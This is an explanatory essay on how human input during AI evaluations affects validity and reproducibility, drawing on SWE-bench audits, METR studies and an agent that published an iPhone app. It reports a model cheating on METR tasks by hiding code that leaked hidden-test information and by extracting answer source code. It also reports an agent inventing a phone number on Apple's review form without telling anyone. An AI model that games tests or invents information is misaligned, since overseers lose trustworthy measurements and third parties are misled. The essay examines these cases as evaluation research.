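# Evaluator-dependent and evaluator-independent benchmarks for AI systems: what changes when people supply input during the test

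## What is fixed before a test and what people supply during it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a common scoring method that any team can run on any system. Since early 2025, researchers have also been giving AI systems long pieces of real work, such as running a small shop or writing a research paper. In some of those tests, people answer the system's questions and fix what breaks while it is working, then judge the work at the end. These results are harder to interpret because people may be responsible for part of the achievement.

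Suppose an online shop's software charges tax twice on discounted goods, and someone wants to know whether an agent can fix it. An agent is a language model that can open files, run commands, and use the output to choose its next step. In one version of the test, the agent gets the code and a description of the fault, then works without further human input. When it stops, a test suite runs on the modified code. The suite is a collection of small programs that each check one behaviour of the code, and the agent succeeds if every check passes.

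In another version, a researcher stays at the keyboard. She tells the agent whether the discount comes off before or after tax when it asks, and renews an expired password when it gets stuck. After an hour, she reads the repair and decides whether she would accept it from a colleague.

A second laboratory could repeat the test-suite version with only the files. It would also need the researcher to repeat the other version, or someone who gives the same answers and applies the same standard.

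The test-suite version is an evaluator-independent benchmark. Before the run, its designers fix the tasks, the permitted inputs and the success condition (the rule for whether a run counts as a success), so the result should not depend on the evaluator, meaning the person or team that runs the test and reports its result. The version with the researcher is an evaluator-dependent evaluation, because its result depends partly on input or judgement that particular people supply while they run or score it.

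Both labels are descriptive and neither is an established term, but several existing vocabularies cover part of the difference. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide, uses "automated benchmark evaluations" for tests close to the evaluator-independent kind. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven dimensions of a test, including the source of the inputs, the style of interaction and the scoring method. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo come closest to the full distinction in a chapter for the OECD. Among their 18 facets, "containedness" concerns whether outside factors, including human participants, can interfere once a test has begun, "judgeability" concerns whether people or programs do the scoring, and "objectivity" concerns whether the test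 has its own specification or adapts to each participant. Their raters applied the facets to 36 tests and found nearly all of them fully contained and virtually all fully independent in specification. There may be no established term for the other kind of test because there were so few of them.

### Where people enter a test

Every test involves people, who can contribute at four points. The two versions of the repair task differ at three of them.

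| Point of entry | Test suite decides | Researcher answers and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the task and success condition | A programmer describes the fault and writes the checks | A programmer describes the fault; the standard stays in the researcher's head |
| Preparing the scaffold | An engineer gives the agent its tools | An engineer gives the agent its tools |
| Acting during the run | Nobody acts | The researcher answers a question and renews a password |
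| Scoring | A program runs the checks | The researcher reads the repair and decides |

Most of the human work in a benchmark goes into writing the task, and this work does not make the benchmark evaluator-dependent. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which agents wrote follow-ups to scientific papers, is an extreme case. Ten scientists proposed 15 research directions and stated the conditions that a successful follow-up must meet. For example, the numbers in a paper had to trace back to an entry in the experiment logs. An AI agent turned their statements into draft rubrics, which are written lists of grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts. A language model then answered the rubric's questions for each of 135 submissions. The scientists set a demanding standard, which no submission met, but they set it before the graded runs began, and every agent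 that worked on a given problem faced the same conditions.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, make the same distinction between annotators, who label a dataset before the test, and evaluators, who assess what the system has produced. This use of "evaluator" is narrower than the one above. If an annotator mislabels an item, the error is the same for every system and every team that runs the test. The score becomes less accurate, but it still doesn't matter who runs the test.

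A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. For the repair task it might be a command line, a file for notes and a rule that sends the output of each command back to the model. Engineers tune scaffolds by watching trial runs, so a scaffold can reflect a good deal of human judgement. In early experiments, Lee and colleagues saw that agents often stopped before they had a complete submission, so they added a loop that relaunches the agent for up to five rounds and has it assess its own workspace, until it judges the submission complete. Because this rule applies to all nine agents, it is part of the test, and another team can copy it if the evaluator publishes it. If a researcher had instead noticed one agent stopping early and told it to carry on, that agent would have had help that the others lacked.

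Human action during the run is the most contentious kind of input. An intervention is any such action that changes what the system can do or knows. The new password changes what the repair agent can do, and the answer about the discount changes what it knows. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo borrow a distinction from educational testing, where an "accommodation" is a change that leaves scores comparable and a "modification" is a change that affects the ability under test. Classifying an intervention this way requires saying what the test is for. Renewing the password looks like an accommodation if the test is meant to show whether the agent can fix code, but it is a modification if the test is meant to show whether the agent can do the job unattended.

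Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend that evaluators allow help with obstacles that are incidental to the ability being tested, and record when, why and how they gave it. Deciding which obstacles are incidental takes judgement. In the paper's own experiment, an agent published an iPhone app, and the researchers concede that they made a judgement call when they blamed one crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent.

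The simplest way to score a test is with a verifier, a program that applies the success condition without human judgement, such as the test suite in the repair task. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for rating benchmarks, gives credit to those that need no human scoring, provided that someone has validated the automatic scoring. It does so because human scoring costs more, limits how widely a benchmark can run and may introduce the scorers' biases. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agree that automatic verification is objective, repeatable and cheap to scale, but note that it limits a test to tasks whose success fits a set of metrics chosen beforehand. They wanted to grade research papers, so they used human experts, and they acknowledge that such a test needs judgement at every step, from choosing the papers to reading the logs.

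A language model with a rubric falls between a verifier and an expert. Its grading involves something like judgement, but no particular person has to be present. It can also grade the same submission differently from one reading to the next. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyses the submissions to *Into the Unknown*, reports that the judge graded each submission four times and that the benchmark combined the four readings into one verdict.

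### Bespoke and scripted input

A test is evaluator-dependent when people compose input or make judgements for that particular run. Bespoke input is human input composed in response to the system's behaviour in that run. Scripted input is human-written input that the designers fix in advance and give identically to every system.

The same sentence can be either kind of input. "The discount comes off before tax" is bespoke if the researcher tells the agent this because it has just asked, and scripted if she puts it in a sheet of tax rules that every agent receives at the start. The weakness of scripted input is that she must guess beforehand what an agent will need to know. An agent that fails because a fact is missing from the sheet may have been able to fix the code.

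Much of the input in ordinary benchmarks is scripted. Carro and colleagues describe most prompting methods as templates, which designers write once and software fills in with each question. Their contrasting example is red teaming, in which people attack a model to make it misbehave. The attackers often work by trial and error, and what they type next depends on what the model has just done.

Runs can differ a great deal without anyone tailoring input to the agent. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, treat a set of tasks as fixed if the starting input is fixed, even when chance or the agent's own decisions make the runs differ. In the test-suite version, two agents may open different files and see different error messages, but nobody chose those messages with either agent in mind.

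Tests can depend on the evaluator to different degrees, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) varies this dependence. In one of its experiments, an AI agent builds a benchmark with one of four levels of human direction. In the first, people give no direction. In the second, someone states the aim in one sentence before the run. In the third, a person decides beforehand what the benchmark should measure and much of how it should do so. In the fourth, a person does the same, but also inspects the results of a round and writes what the agent should do next. Directions written before the run, however detailed, could be given unchanged to any other agent, but the notes written between rounds could not, because they respond to one agent's results.

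It is tempting to measure dependence by the amount of human time. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* offers a formula for doing so. The project proposes "centaur evaluations", which test a person and an AI system as a team, and it writes the performance *Y* of a team with model *i* as

*Y* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*)

where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the number of minutes of human time. The AI system alone scores *f*ᵢ(*K*, 0), the person alone scores *f*ᵢ(0, *L*), and the team scores *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*). A centaur evaluation sets out to measure the team, so the human share is no defect in it. Trouble starts when an evaluator measures *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*) and readers take it for *f*ᵢ(*K*, 0), which is easily done if the report says little about the help. Minutes are a rough guide even so. Naming the faulty file takes a researcher five seconds and may settle the whole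 task, while an hour spent restarting a crashed server may tell the agent nothing.

### Validity, reproducibility and replication

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Multiple-choice questions are the standard example of a format with weak construct validity. They are easy to grade, but, as Kapoor and colleagues point out in the essay version of their paper, people rarely use language models to answer them, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well a model works in practice. The repair task has a milder form of the same problem. A patch can pass every check and still be code that no maintainer would accept, and the researcher who reads it would probably notice.

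A result is reproducible if running the same procedure again gives the same result. If the repair agent passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday with the same files and the same scaffold, the result of a single run is not reproducible. Evaluators usually address this by running the agent many times and reporting how often it passes. This is much easier when a verifier does the scoring than when each run takes an hour of a researcher's attention.

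In a replication by another evaluator, a different team repeats the test and supplies its own human input. A second researcher would answer the agent's questions and judge the repair in her own way. Academic reviewing shows how much difference this can make. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Statisticians can estimate how much of a score comes from the evaluator when several evaluators test each system, but most tests with heavy human input have only one.

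### From question-and-answer tests to open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues arrange evaluations along a gradient of five levels, from cheap and automatic to long and labour-intensive:

1. Question-and-answer tests, such as MMLU and GPQA, which mostly check knowledge.
2. Open-ended chat tests, such as WildBench, in which the system writes a free answer to one message or a short exchange.
3. Agent benchmarks that record only the outcome, such as SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software.
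4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis, in which researchers also study the record of what the agent did. The time-horizon tasks of METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, belong here.
5. Open-world evaluations, in which agents attempt a few long tasks in real settings and researchers assess the work qualitatively.

The boundaries are loose, and the paper classifies a test by its overall pattern on five dimensions. These are openness (whether the test involves live users, services or platforms), complexity and duration (whether a person would need days or weeks), the number of tasks, human intervention (whether people may help the agent past incidental obstacles) and the method of evaluation (whether the finding is based mainly on a close reading of logs or on an average score). The argument for allowing intervention is that it helps with elicitation, which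 means bringing out the best performance a system is capable of. An agent that could finish a month's work but stops at a CAPTCHA on the first day will look incapable unless someone solves the CAPTCHA.

The gradient is an imperfect guide to evaluator-dependence because only human intervention and the method of evaluation directly affect whether a benchmark is evaluator-dependent. OpenAI designed GDPval, its test of professional work, for experts to grade by hand. A variant called GDPval-AA uses a language model as the grader, and this change at one entry point, scoring, is enough to change the classification. Kapoor and colleagues remark that the same task can therefore be either evaluator-dependent or evaluator-independent.

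Not every open-world evaluation involves human help during the run. The paper compares ten of them and lists the human role as only setup in five, monitoring in two, collaboration in two and a mixture in one. This classification is not entirely consistent. One of the five setup-only evaluations is a livestream in which Anthropic's model Claude played a Pokémon game, but the paper elsewhere cites that run as an example of a test with human intervention.

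## SWE-bench and METR's time-horizon tasks: success conditions fixed in advance

The test-suite version of the repair task closely resembles SWE-bench, where hidden tests determine whether an agent has fixed a real bug in open-source software. AI companies came to report SWE-bench scores routinely when launching models, and several teams have since checked whether the scores measure what they appear to measure.

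### How a SWE-bench task is built and scored

The designers drew the tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Each task starts from an issue, which is a report of a fault, and from the pull request that fixed it. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge into the main code or turn down. The ones in SWE-bench contain both a fix and some tests for it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the rest of the procedure:

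1. The designers take the code as it stood before the fix.
2. They sort the tests into two groups. Tests in one group fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in, so they show whether the fault is gone. Tests in the other group pass both before and after, so they show whether a change has broken something else.
3. The agent gets the old code and the text of the issue. It does not see the tests.
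4. When the agent has finished editing, a program runs both groups of tests on its version of the code. The agent succeeds if every test passes.

The programmers who wrote these tests were checking changes to their own projects and had no reason to make the tests fair to someone who had read only the issue. OpenAI therefore asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers looked at each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem, such as a vague issue or an unfair test. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified, and its model GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had understated what the model could do.

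### The case for fixing the conditions

Once the tests exist, scoring another run takes very little work. OpenAI later ran its o3 model on the problems 64 times to see which ones it solved only some of the time. A researcher judging the repairs by hand would have had to read about 30,000 of them to learn the same thing.

Fixed conditions also let people compare systems that they never tested side by side. A team can run this year's model on the tasks that last year's model attempted, and a university group can show that its new method works with results that others can check. Kapoor and colleagues, who argue for open-world evaluations, concede this point and cite the statistician David Donoho, who called the culture of benchmarking the "secret sauce" behind the success of machine learning. They also accept that open-world evaluations are a poor way to rank agents, because evaluators usually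 run them only once or a few times, so chance may affect the results more than the choice of agent does.

The strongest argument for a fixed test may be that it gives the evaluator no opportunity to help. An AI company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, and a researcher who answers the agent's questions can unintentionally give too much away. When the rules are written down, other people can spot a departure from them, and it is easier to correct than an overly generous hint. In September 2025 the organisers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found that the top entry on their leaderboard had used the wrong time limits. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the developers resubmitted with the correct limits and regained first place.

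These advantages depend on how much the evaluators fix in advance. SWE-bench specifies the tasks and the tests but not the scaffold, and the research institute Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifts the score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. The set of tasks can also vary. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. Giving every model the same simple scaffold makes the comparison fair, but some models would do better with the software their own developers built for them. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the developers' own products for finding out what the best systems can do.

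### What the audits found

A hidden test in SWE-bench can check for something that the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI's 2024 post gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user reported that a function ignored an option called "copy". While discussing the pull request, the project's developers decided to retire the option and agreed on the wording of a warning about it. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code gives that warning in exactly those words, but the agent sees neither the warning nor the discussion. The success condition therefore depends on input that the original programmer received from colleagues and the agent does not get.

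The 2024 screening was meant to remove such cases, but it missed many. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description:

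- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix could do without. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention this name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra behaviour. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
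- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4%. That rate can't be applied to the full set, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and an unfair test is one of the main reasons a good model might fail. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Problems with tests that are too easy to pass would mostly be among those 362, since o3 would have solved them every time.

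An agent that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. Models could still gain from contamination, that is, from having seen the problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a recollection that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of the original fixes from memory. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, because its own models compete on this benchmark, but it published examples that others can check.

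OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. This estimate is for the whole public set, unlike the 59.4%, although nobody looked as closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

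Some of the broken tasks make SWE-bench Pro too hard because their tests are overly strict and fail good code, while others make it too easy because their tests cover too little and let incomplete fixes through. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public set, and only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so these models must have passed some of the broken ones. The two reviews also differed over how many tasks had weak tests. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and their supervisor. Deciding whether the tests are fair takes a good deal of judgement, even though running them takes none.

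### Maintainers review the patches that passed

The audits examined the tests. For a more direct check, published in March, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers judged each patch much as they would in their normal work, either accepting it or asking for changes and giving a reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

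Human reviewers can be harsh or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted received an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, a model's adjusted score was about 24 percentage points lower than its test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

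Maintainers rejected many of the patches for poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. This might not matter to someone who only wants to know whether an agent can fix a bug. But maintainers also rejected patches for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported bug, problems the hidden tests are supposed to catch.

METR also looked for the opposite error, where the tests fail a patch that a maintainer would accept. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid one for only a single issue. OpenAI may have found more flaws, in 82 problems, partly because it looked among the hardest problems, while METR's sample was small, not random, and drawn from three of the 12 projects. An unfair test also doesn't change the result when the agent's patch is wrong anyway. METR's main result assumes that maintainers would reject every patch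 that fails the tests. This is probably a little unfair to the agents, but correcting for the error rate in METR's small sample barely changed the scores.

The study doesn't show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR suspects that better prompting would remove many of the complaints about quality. Letting the agents respond to comments would have been more realistic, but those comments would then have become bespoke input, and an agent might have done better with a patient reviewer than with a curt one.

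The maintainers' verdicts were not always consistent with earlier decisions. They rejected about a third of the 47 human patches, all of which the projects had already merged, whereas the hidden tests pass all 47 every time. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, because the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and were judging old code. Most of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the study can't show how often two of them would have agreed.

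### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, also relies on tasks with fixed success conditions. It expresses an AI system's ability as a length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To calculate it, METR fits a curve to the results of many tasks of different lengths. If *t* is the time that a person needs, the curve gives the chance of success as

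*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *t*))

where *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* = 0.5, which works out as *T*₅₀ = e^(*a*/*b*). A system with a horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

The time horizon depends on what counts as success. METR applied the same method to the patches in its maintainer study. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when the hidden tests determined success and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the same code. Both numbers are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length.

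In June 2026, METR (2026) met a harder version of this problem when it tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's usual suite contains more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than it had seen from any other public model on the same scaffold. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

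METR then calculated the time horizon under three different rules:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Counting the cheating runs as failures seems fair, because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But it might have managed the task honestly without the shortcut, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Discarding the runs avoids guessing either way, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. Counting the runs as successes can be defended if cheating is just another way to solve a problem, but the suite can't support the resulting horizon of 270 hours.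 That is nearly seven working weeks, and the longest tasks take about a day. The fitted curve stays above 50% for every task in the suite, so the horizon comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the data.

METR had fixed its tasks in advance and had a standing rule for cheating, but it still had to work out which runs the rule applied to. A team with a stricter or looser view of forbidden methods could get a different horizon from the same logs. METR adds that the amount of cheating may depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so another team might not get similar logs. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

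### Prompting an agent to continue

People can also affect a fixed test while it is running. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), an agent gets ten hours on one powerful graphics processor to train a small language model. The agent's score depends on how well that model does on standard benchmarks, such as maths and coding tests. Scoring is automatic and, according to Epoch AI, the rules permit no human interaction.

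Some agents stop long before the ten hours are up. The PostTrainBench leaderboard therefore lists GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 twice each, once for an ordinary run and once as "Reprompted", meaning that someone manually told the agent to continue each time it stopped early.

Telling an agent to continue gives it no information about how to train a model, but it does let the agent use working time that would otherwise have gone unused. Like the new password in the repair task, the prompt is an accommodation if the benchmark is meant to measure skill at training models, but a modification if it is meant to measure autonomous work, which is the aim that Rank and colleagues state. Listing the two entries separately lets readers choose the one that measures what they want to know. Comparing the reprompted GPT-5.5 with a rival that nobody prompted would still be unfair. An automatic rule that restarts every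 agent, like the relaunch loop in *Into the Unknown*, would make that comparison fair without requiring anyone to intervene.

### Repeatable scores that are wrong

SWE-bench's problems are common among agent benchmarks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe two conditions that a sound benchmark must meet. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the scoring method reports a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Put together, they require that

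target ability ⇔ completed task ⇔ passing score

An agent's test result doesn't always reflect whether it can fix the bug. It may fail the scikit-learn task because it can't guess the wording of a warning, or pass the tests with a patch that doesn't fix the bug.

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Some flaws changed performance estimates by up to 100% in relative terms. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing a single job. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct solutions by 31 percentage points because it ran the code on too narrow a range of inputs. In τ-bench, a customer-service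 benchmark, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks.

Running these benchmarks again would not have exposed the errors. The silent agent would pass the same airline tasks in any laboratory, and a correct pylint fix with the wrong function name would fail every time. Repeatable scores can still be wrong, so agreement between laboratories is no evidence that they are measuring the right thing. To find such errors, someone has to compare the scores with the work. The checklist's recommendations include writing a program that solves each task, to prove that a solution exists, and investigating odd results, such as an agent that fails the easy tasks or succeeds only on the hard ones. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that was still in development. The changes cut its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage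 points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

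## Publishing an iPhone app: counting human interventions

Kapoor and colleagues set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly. In its first experiment, people were free to help the agent from the start, and the number of times they had to do so was one of the results. On the PostTrainBench leaderboard, by contrast, a run in which someone told the agent to continue is an exception with its own label. CRUX has since moved on to testing whether agents can do AI research.

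### The task and the scoring

The agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test coding, so the researchers were more interested in the bureaucracy that comes afterwards. A developer has to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, publish a privacy policy on a public web page and fill in Apple's compliance forms. If Apple's reviewers reject the app, the developer has to work out what is wrong and resubmit it. The process often takes several days. The researchers wanted to learn before spammers did whether agents could do all this nearly unaided, because Apple might then soon face thousands of automated submissions.

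The researchers used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can operate a browser and keep working for days. OpenClaw is an open-source project run by a foundation, according to Engadget's *There's now an OpenClaw app for iOS and Android phones*. The agent had almost complete control of a virtual Mac, along with accounts at GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer service. The researchers handled two steps themselves, setting up the developer account and releasing the finished app to the public, because Apple's policies require a person to do them.

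The main success condition, fixed in advance, was publication. Apple's reviewers applied it, so the researchers did not have to judge the app themselves. As a second measure, the researchers counted manual interventions, separating unavoidable ones, such as those required by an Apple policy, from those that reflected a limitation of the agent. Fewer interventions of the second kind meant a more autonomous agent.

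Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was being evaluated, that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and that it could freely hand over some obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors). Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a serious problem for a study of their honesty. The researchers considered it a smaller problem here, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. They also worried that without these instructions the agent would avoid asking for help it legitimately needed, and so look less capable than it was.

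### Two dry runs and one real run

Setting up the virtual Mac, the accounts and the logging took about eight person-hours and $50 in model fees. The researchers then did two dry runs to find faults in the set-up, stopping before submission to avoid adding test apps to Apple's queue. They found and fixed several problems with the scaffold. During these runs, when a command hung because the Mac was waiting for someone to grant permission, the agent took a screenshot and simulated a mouse click on "Allow".

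Dry runs are sensible, but they affect the intervention count. Time spent fixing a fault found in rehearsal counts as set-up, while fixing the same fault during the real run counts as an intervention. A team that rehearsed more thoroughly could therefore report fewer interventions for the same agent. The only failure that the researchers counted against the agent occurred while it was monitoring Apple's review, a stage that neither dry run had reached.

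In the real run, the agent needed about 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later without substantive objections, and it went on sale. Because there was no rejection, the researchers could not see how the agent would deal with one, which they had hoped to observe.

The whole run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had reached a decision. The researchers had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of 30. At first this cost $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days of waiting. Partway through, the agent began, unprompted, to hand the checks to subagents (helpers that don't need the whole history of the task) and to keep shorter memory files, which cut the cost to $3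 an hour. The $1,000 is therefore a poor estimate of what it costs an agent to publish an app, because most of it resulted from Apple's queue and the researchers' choice of setting.

This was also a single run, so an agent that succeeds only one time in ten could have produced the same result. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, treating the result as evidence of what an agent can do under favourable conditions and making no claim about how often it would succeed.

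### Five interventions, of which one counted

The headline result is that the agent needed one avoidable intervention. People actually stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues give the fullest list in the footnotes to the essay version of their paper:

| What people did | Reason | Did Apple require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in to the Apple developer account | The agent had to ask them to do it | Unclear |
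| Approved a two-factor authentication prompt | Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs | Yes |
| Restarted OpenClaw | Its background process had crashed | No |
| Approved the release of the app | Apple's policy requires a person's approval | Yes |
| Replied when the agent could not find its credentials | The agent had lost track of login details that it already had | No |

The researchers attributed the first four to Apple's requirements or to flaws in their own set-up, and counted only the last one against the agent. They reasoned that the first four were unrelated to the agent's ability. For example, no agent can click on a dialog that Apple has closed to software.

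Excluding only the interventions Apple required raises the count from one to two, because the crash is then included. The count may be three, depending on the reason for the login. The paper's appendix doesn't mention the login and names only three kinds of obstacle for the four uncounted interventions, so the login may have been another case of Apple's block on simulated clicks or something else. Counting every intervention gives five.

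These counts are all correct, but they are useful for different purposes. All five interventions matter to anyone who plans to leave an agent alone for ten days, because if nobody is there to help, it makes no difference why the agent has stopped. A count of one is more useful for judging how much of the work the model still can't do. Neither count is ideal for Apple, because a spammer cares about how much human work each app takes, and a single click counts the same as an hour of troubleshooting. A spammer who has to approve every release by hand could still publish a great many apps.

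The crash is the hardest case to classify. The researchers judged that the infrastructure was to blame, which seems fair if the experiment tested only Claude Opus 4.6, since the model did not cause the crash. But they also wanted to evaluate OpenClaw as a general-purpose scaffold, and they kept most of its default settings so that the results would reflect what an ordinary user could expect. An ordinary user would also have had to restart OpenClaw. If the test covers the model and the scaffold together, a crash in the scaffold is one of the findings.

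The intervention that counted was small. The agent had received credentials for the Apple developer account but couldn't find them, so it asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the earlier credentials and dealing with the two-factor prompt. The agent searched its memory but didn't follow the suggestion. It found an access key for Apple's system still stored in a hidden folder and used it to resume monitoring without signing in.

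The team member's reply was bespoke input, but it contained little that the agent had not already received, and the agent didn't follow the advice. Perhaps any reply would have made it search again, but we can't tell from one run. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the failure to memory management and say that the underlying ability was intact. That is a little generous, because keeping track of passwords and files is a large part of what an agent has to be able to do on a ten-day job. For the same reason, they were right to count the intervention.

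### The invented phone number

Apple asks for a phone number on its review form. The researchers had not given the agent one, and instead of asking them, it made up a plausible number from those reserved for use in fiction. The researchers were checking the agent's progress once a day, mainly to make sure that it hadn't silently stalled, and they found the invented number only when they reviewed the logs after Apple had approved the app.

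The invented number didn't add to the intervention count because nobody stepped in. It was arguably a worse error than losing the credentials, because the agent gave false information to another company and told no one. When it lost the credentials, it admitted that it was stuck and asked for help. The essay's summary reports two errors, one of which required an intervention. The paper's abstract mentions only one intervention, which was avoidable, so someone who reads just the abstract won't learn that the agent made anything up.

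The scoring may have contributed to the problem, because penalizing avoidable requests gives an agent a reason not to make them. The researchers suggest that their instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent the phone number. They had told it that some kinds of help would not be penalized, but a missing phone number is not much like a CAPTCHA, so it may have been unclear whether asking for one would count against the agent. Asking would have raised the total number of interventions to six. If the researchers had judged the request avoidable, the headline count of avoidable interventions would have risen to two.

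Closer supervision could have had the same effect on the score. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that future evaluations use a second agent to watch the first and flag anything odd as it happens. If such a monitor had spotted the invented number and a researcher had corrected it before submission, the agent would have behaved the same way, but the team would have had another intervention to report, probably one that counted against the agent. A low count alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent made few mistakes or people missed them.

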